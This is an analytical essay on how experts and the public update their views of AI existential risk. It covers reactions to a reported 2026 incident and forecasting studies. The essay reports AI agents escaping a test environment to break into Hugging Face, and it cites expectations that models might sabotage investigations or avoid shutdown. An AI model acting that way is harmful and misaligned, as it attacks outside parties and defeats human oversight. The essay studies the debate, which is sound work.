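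Critics of the industry mostly objected to how OpenAI described the incident. On July 22, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that people who called the models "rogue" were confusing autonomy with a badly designed reward for a task OpenAI had set. By July 23, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, had told Hindustan Times that it was "primarily a public-relations story" meant to make OpenAI's technology look powerful. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru also called OpenAI's announcement marketing but thought it played down what the company had done, according to The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026).

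On September 29, Marcus (2026) responded in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* to a report that OpenAI executives had ignored employees' warnings about security. He called this "exactly the nightmare I have been warning about for the last three years." He also wrote that the "so-called rogue agents" do what they are programmed to do. He was angry at a company for taking risks and at a government for failing to stop it, and he can hold that view without thinking that AI will escape human control.

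Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote after METR's report that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She was describing how serious the incident felt, not estimating the probability of takeover. She added that she was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late. Ryan Greenblatt, another investigator, expected that AI models might try to sabotage future investigations they were helping with.

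Two Democratic representatives quoted in the press were also alarmed. Greg Casar called the incident "extremely alarming" in July and asked for mandatory independent testing. After METR's report, Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that the incident was unprecedented as far as he knew, and that companies should have to report such incidents.

One of the few numerical changes of view was toward optimism. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make slowing AI development possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who is among the concerned, became more hopeful after the letter. Alexander reckons that Kokotajlo raised his estimate of humanity's chances of survival by a few percentage points. Nate Soares thought the letter was too little, too late. If an accident leads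 people to act, it can therefore make a concerned person less worried about the outcome even as they become more worried about the technology.

### Whether the reactions fit Plous

Some reactions resemble those of Plous's readers. Delangue and Marcus both said that events confirmed what they had long argued, and Khlaaf and Cotra focused on different parts of the story. But those of Plous's readers who supported the technology became more certain that it was safe, whereas none of the critics quoted here said that the break-in had made AI seem safer. Judging by Alexander's reply, Cowen came closest, because he took the mild harm as a good sign.

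Critics usually argued that the incident revealed little new about AI, which amounts to a likelihood ratio near 1. This position is consistent if they already expected capable hacking tools to escape weak test environments. Khlaaf may have expected this, since she said that few people understand the limits of such environments. But a skeptic who had been confident that AI agents would not attack outsiders on their own should have become more worried.

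The reactions therefore fit parallel updating with unequal steps somewhat better than they fit Plous's findings. Altman, Cotra and the two representatives expressed more alarm, while many critics didn't change their views. Such unequal steps would widen the log-odds gap even though nobody became less worried.

This is a weak judgment, because it rests on public statements, which don't measure what people believed before and after an event. Reporters and bloggers chose whom to quote, and several speakers had a company, a cause or a reputation to defend. A skeptic who became slightly more worried might not have said so. Researchers studying nuclear power had better data. *The impact of accident attention, ideology, and environmentalism on american attitudes* used a panel of Americans surveyed first in early 2010, then after that year's Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and again just after Fukushima.

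## What surveys and structured debates show about the AI risk split

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports each side's estimates about AI before and after eight weeks of argument, though only 22 people took part.

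### Eight weeks of argument

Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting near-term events, and the other two were domain experts. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. Because the organizers chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups does not measure how divided experts are in general.

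The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The two groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views.

Rosenberg and colleagues judged that both groups could summarize the opposing arguments well during the project and in later surveys. They consider this moderate evidence against the idea that the split persists because the two sides don't understand each other.

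The table shows estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The project defined existential catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Log-odds gap between the medians | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Mean of the skeptics | 0.54% | 0.46% |
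| Mean of the concerned | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Log-odds gap between the means | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Neither the medians nor the means show polarization. The two sides' medians moved slightly closer together, but almost two-fifths of the narrowing in log-odds came from a rise of 0.02 percentage points in the skeptics' median, which could easily be noise. Judging by the means, both groups became a little less worried and the gap between them hardly changed.

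Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk, and one of them dropped from 60% to 30%. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to discuss regulation. Skeptics who already expected society to respond had less to learn from this news. Only one of the six cited something closer to an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

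Estimates also varied widely within each camp. At the end, the skeptics' estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and the concerned participants' from 2.4% to 55%. The highest skeptic estimate was close to the lowest concerned one, while the skeptics' highest and lowest estimates were 9.9 apart in log-odds, nearly twice the gap between the camps' medians.

### What each side thought would change its mind

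The project's main task was to find crux questions, which ask about events that people can observe fairly soon, usually by 2030, and that would change their estimate of the long-term risk. Participants forecast how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers chose 33 of about 250 ideas for ten-minute forecasts and four for roughly hour-long ones.

A good crux question has to be informative on average, so a question about an event that would greatly change someone's forecast but almost certainly won't happen scores badly. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. This person's estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. At least half of each group had a question roughly this informative, which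 the researchers rate at 5% to 10% of the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

Even a question that is informative to both sides may not bring them together. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of people from opposite camps from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

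This is partly because, if two people agree on how likely an event is and both obey Reflection, learning whether it happens will on average leave each person's risk estimate unchanged, so the gap in percentage points cannot shrink on average. The gap can be expected to narrow only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

In an invented example, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% gives such an event a 20% chance, and would move to 0.3% if it happened and 0.05% if it didn't. A concerned person who puts the risk at 25% gives the event a 50% chance, and would move to 30% if it happened and 20% if it didn't. An onlooker who averages their two forecasts gives the event a 35% chance, and should expect the gap between them to shrink from 24.9 percentage points to an average of 23.4.

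In this example, the gap would widen to about 30 points if the event happened and narrow to about 20 if it didn't. But the log-odds gap would fall from 5.8 to 5.0 if the event happened, because the skeptic would learn more from it than the concerned person would, and rise to 6.2 if it didn't.

The actual debate over AI risk seems to work in a similar way. Skeptics mostly found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Concerned participants would be reassured by years of progress without such demonstrations.

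The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to this question but doesn't settle it, because breaking into other companies' systems is not self-replication or resisting shutdown. The criteria are also ambiguous. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether avoiding shutdown meant keeping copies with several cloud providers or breaking into secured private computing clusters, which would be much harder. If an AI did only the first, the two camps could disagree about whether the event had happened.

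The most informative questions also differed between the camps. Those for the concerned tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while those for the skeptics tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Much of the evidence that would move one side would therefore barely change the other's views. Rosenberg and colleagues also found "divergent cruxes", questions whose answers should, according to the participants' own forecasts, leave opponents further apart on average.

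Another highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because trusted people changing their minds would be a sign of surprising new information. But if members of a camp all wait for one another to react, the camp may respond to evidence too slowly.

### How much of the split is about timing

The two sides agreed about much of the future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the skeptics.

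When asked about a broader range of disasters over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a probability of 30% and the concerned group gave 40%, a log-odds gap of only 0.4. The longer deadline probably accounts for most of this agreement. When the deadline stayed at 2100 and the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 1% and 32%, a log-odds gap of 3.8.

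The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Evidence from the next few years is unlikely to settle whether either starting point is right for AI.

The skeptics still took the risk seriously. One wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the group broadly agreed that even a 0.1% to 1% risk was frighteningly high. Another told the researchers that the policy response should be the same whether AI had a 1% or a 25% chance of killing 60% of humanity.

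### The 2022 tournament and its first results

The skeptics came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. That is a log-odds gap of 2.1, much smaller than the gap between the people the institute later picked because they disagreed.

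Participants had four months of discussion and an incentive to share their best arguments, yet neither side moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. They note that people who believed strongly in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, where events could soon prove them wrong. These people also overestimated how worried others were about the long-term risk.

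The lack of movement is weak evidence of bias. People who already know the arguments should not move much when they hear them again, and biased processing of the kind Lord and his colleagues described should have pushed the groups apart. The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts may also have other explanations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the groups got similar results where clear past data existed and disagreed mainly about things that had never happened. Without such data, forecasters must rely more on their priors, and evidence may be more ambiguous because feedback is rare.

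By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
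| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results was two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 65, but all four depended on how fast AI models improved, so the true ratio is much smaller. The results support the experts' view of how fast AI would progress, but not necessarily their view of how dangerous it would be.

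Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with views on long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute used risk forecasts from the tournament, so the comparison can't show whether anyone who was wrong about AI progress later changed their mind about the danger. The comparison also combines AI with other subjects, such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

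The 2023 project suggests that the effect would be small, because participants did not regard progress in most AI capabilities as a strong crux and the skeptics already expected powerful AI by 2100. But AI reached gold-medal level in mathematics in 2025, and the median superforecaster's prediction, made only three years before, was ten years too late. A skeptic whose low estimate depends on slow change should therefore have become at least slightly more worried.

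### How experts explain their views

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, most of them academic AI researchers, and found two clusters of belief. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. Despite this split, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

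The background beliefs in these clusters could make people diverge. Someone who thinks AI is a tool will see a break-in by AI agents as a fault in how a company used it, while someone who expects AI to have its own drives will see it as an early sign of those drives. But the clusters don't show which belief came first. People may decide that the risk is low and then adopt the views that go with it.

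Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety research were less concerned, and suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. But the correlation between knowing this idea and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, who studied the arguments for weeks and stayed skeptical. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

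In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several AI models to break down statements about AI by expert guests on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. The models sorted the claims behind each conclusion into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions. The researchers compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for contradictory claims. A root disagreement is one that would remain even if the two sides resolved their other disagreements.

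| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all claims in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Disagreements about definitions make up the rest. Koçak and colleagues conclude that opponents rarely disagree about current facts. That is true relative to how often the guests discuss facts, but almost one in five root disagreements is still about facts.

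One of their examples compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee control of superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could make another system's failure recoverable.

This pattern fits the background belief account best. Someone who thinks good systems can contain bad ones should find a contained accident more reassuring than someone who doesn't, even if the two agree on every detail of what happened. Parallel updating can easily explain disagreements over forecasts, because people with different priors expect different futures even when they read each new finding alike. It has more trouble explaining disagreements over causes, which can lead people to assign different likelihood ratios to the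 same finding.

Biased processing could affect which causes and forecasts people find plausible, as well as making them reject unwelcome findings. If it only made people reject findings, one would expect more disputes about facts, which are easier to check than causes and forecasts. The podcast data are little help in testing Dorst's account because they don't record whether guests doubted that their own confidence was rational.

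Podcasts are also an imperfect guide to belief. Guests choose arguments that will persuade an audience, and Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be the arguments that led the guests to their opinions. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one claim that the guest never stated and the models had to infer. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but this check did not cover how the models later sorted the disagreements. That sorting can be debatable. For example, the models classified as factual a dispute over whether society's past success with countermeasures applies to unrecoverable risks, though it could equally be causal.

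The method also pairs guests who may have spoken years apart, with different facts about AI available to each. Because it compares arguments rather than following people over time, it can't show whether evidence changed anyone's mind.

### Measuring change in larger groups

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Measuring whether the split has grown since then would require asking the same people the same question again and reporting the full spread of answers. The median could stay the same even if more answers moved toward both extremes, and a new sample could differ because different people responded. The tournament and the adversarial collaboration collected their risk estimates in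 2022 and 2023, so neither can show how experts reacted to the events of 2026.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed attendees before and after an evening event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the case that AI could cause extinction, and Greg Kestin then put counterarguments and questions to him for about 35 minutes. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered the same questions both times. Their mean estimate of the risk, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered theirs, and the rest stayed in the same range.

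| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

People's starting estimates did not significantly predict who moved, as one would expect if the worried and the less worried responded alike. Familiarity with the subject mattered more. People who knew it well gave about the same estimates as newcomers before the event, but lower ones afterwards. The event created a small new disagreement, mainly because newcomers moved further. Their larger shift is reasonable if the others had already taken the arguments into account, which may also explain why months of debate moved forecasters so little. The apparent fall among experts comes from only two people.

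These results provide little evidence about the wider split. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already thought that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker and the moderator ran it. Kestin and Soares note that people may have felt pressure to report more concern after the talk.

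Field's survey included a randomized experiment. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read one of four texts, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Ratings shifted slightly toward concern, but no text had a clear effect. Field suggests that experts' worldviews resist change. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Field also does not report the changes separately for worried and skeptical readers, so we cannot tell whether the same text moved the two groups apart.
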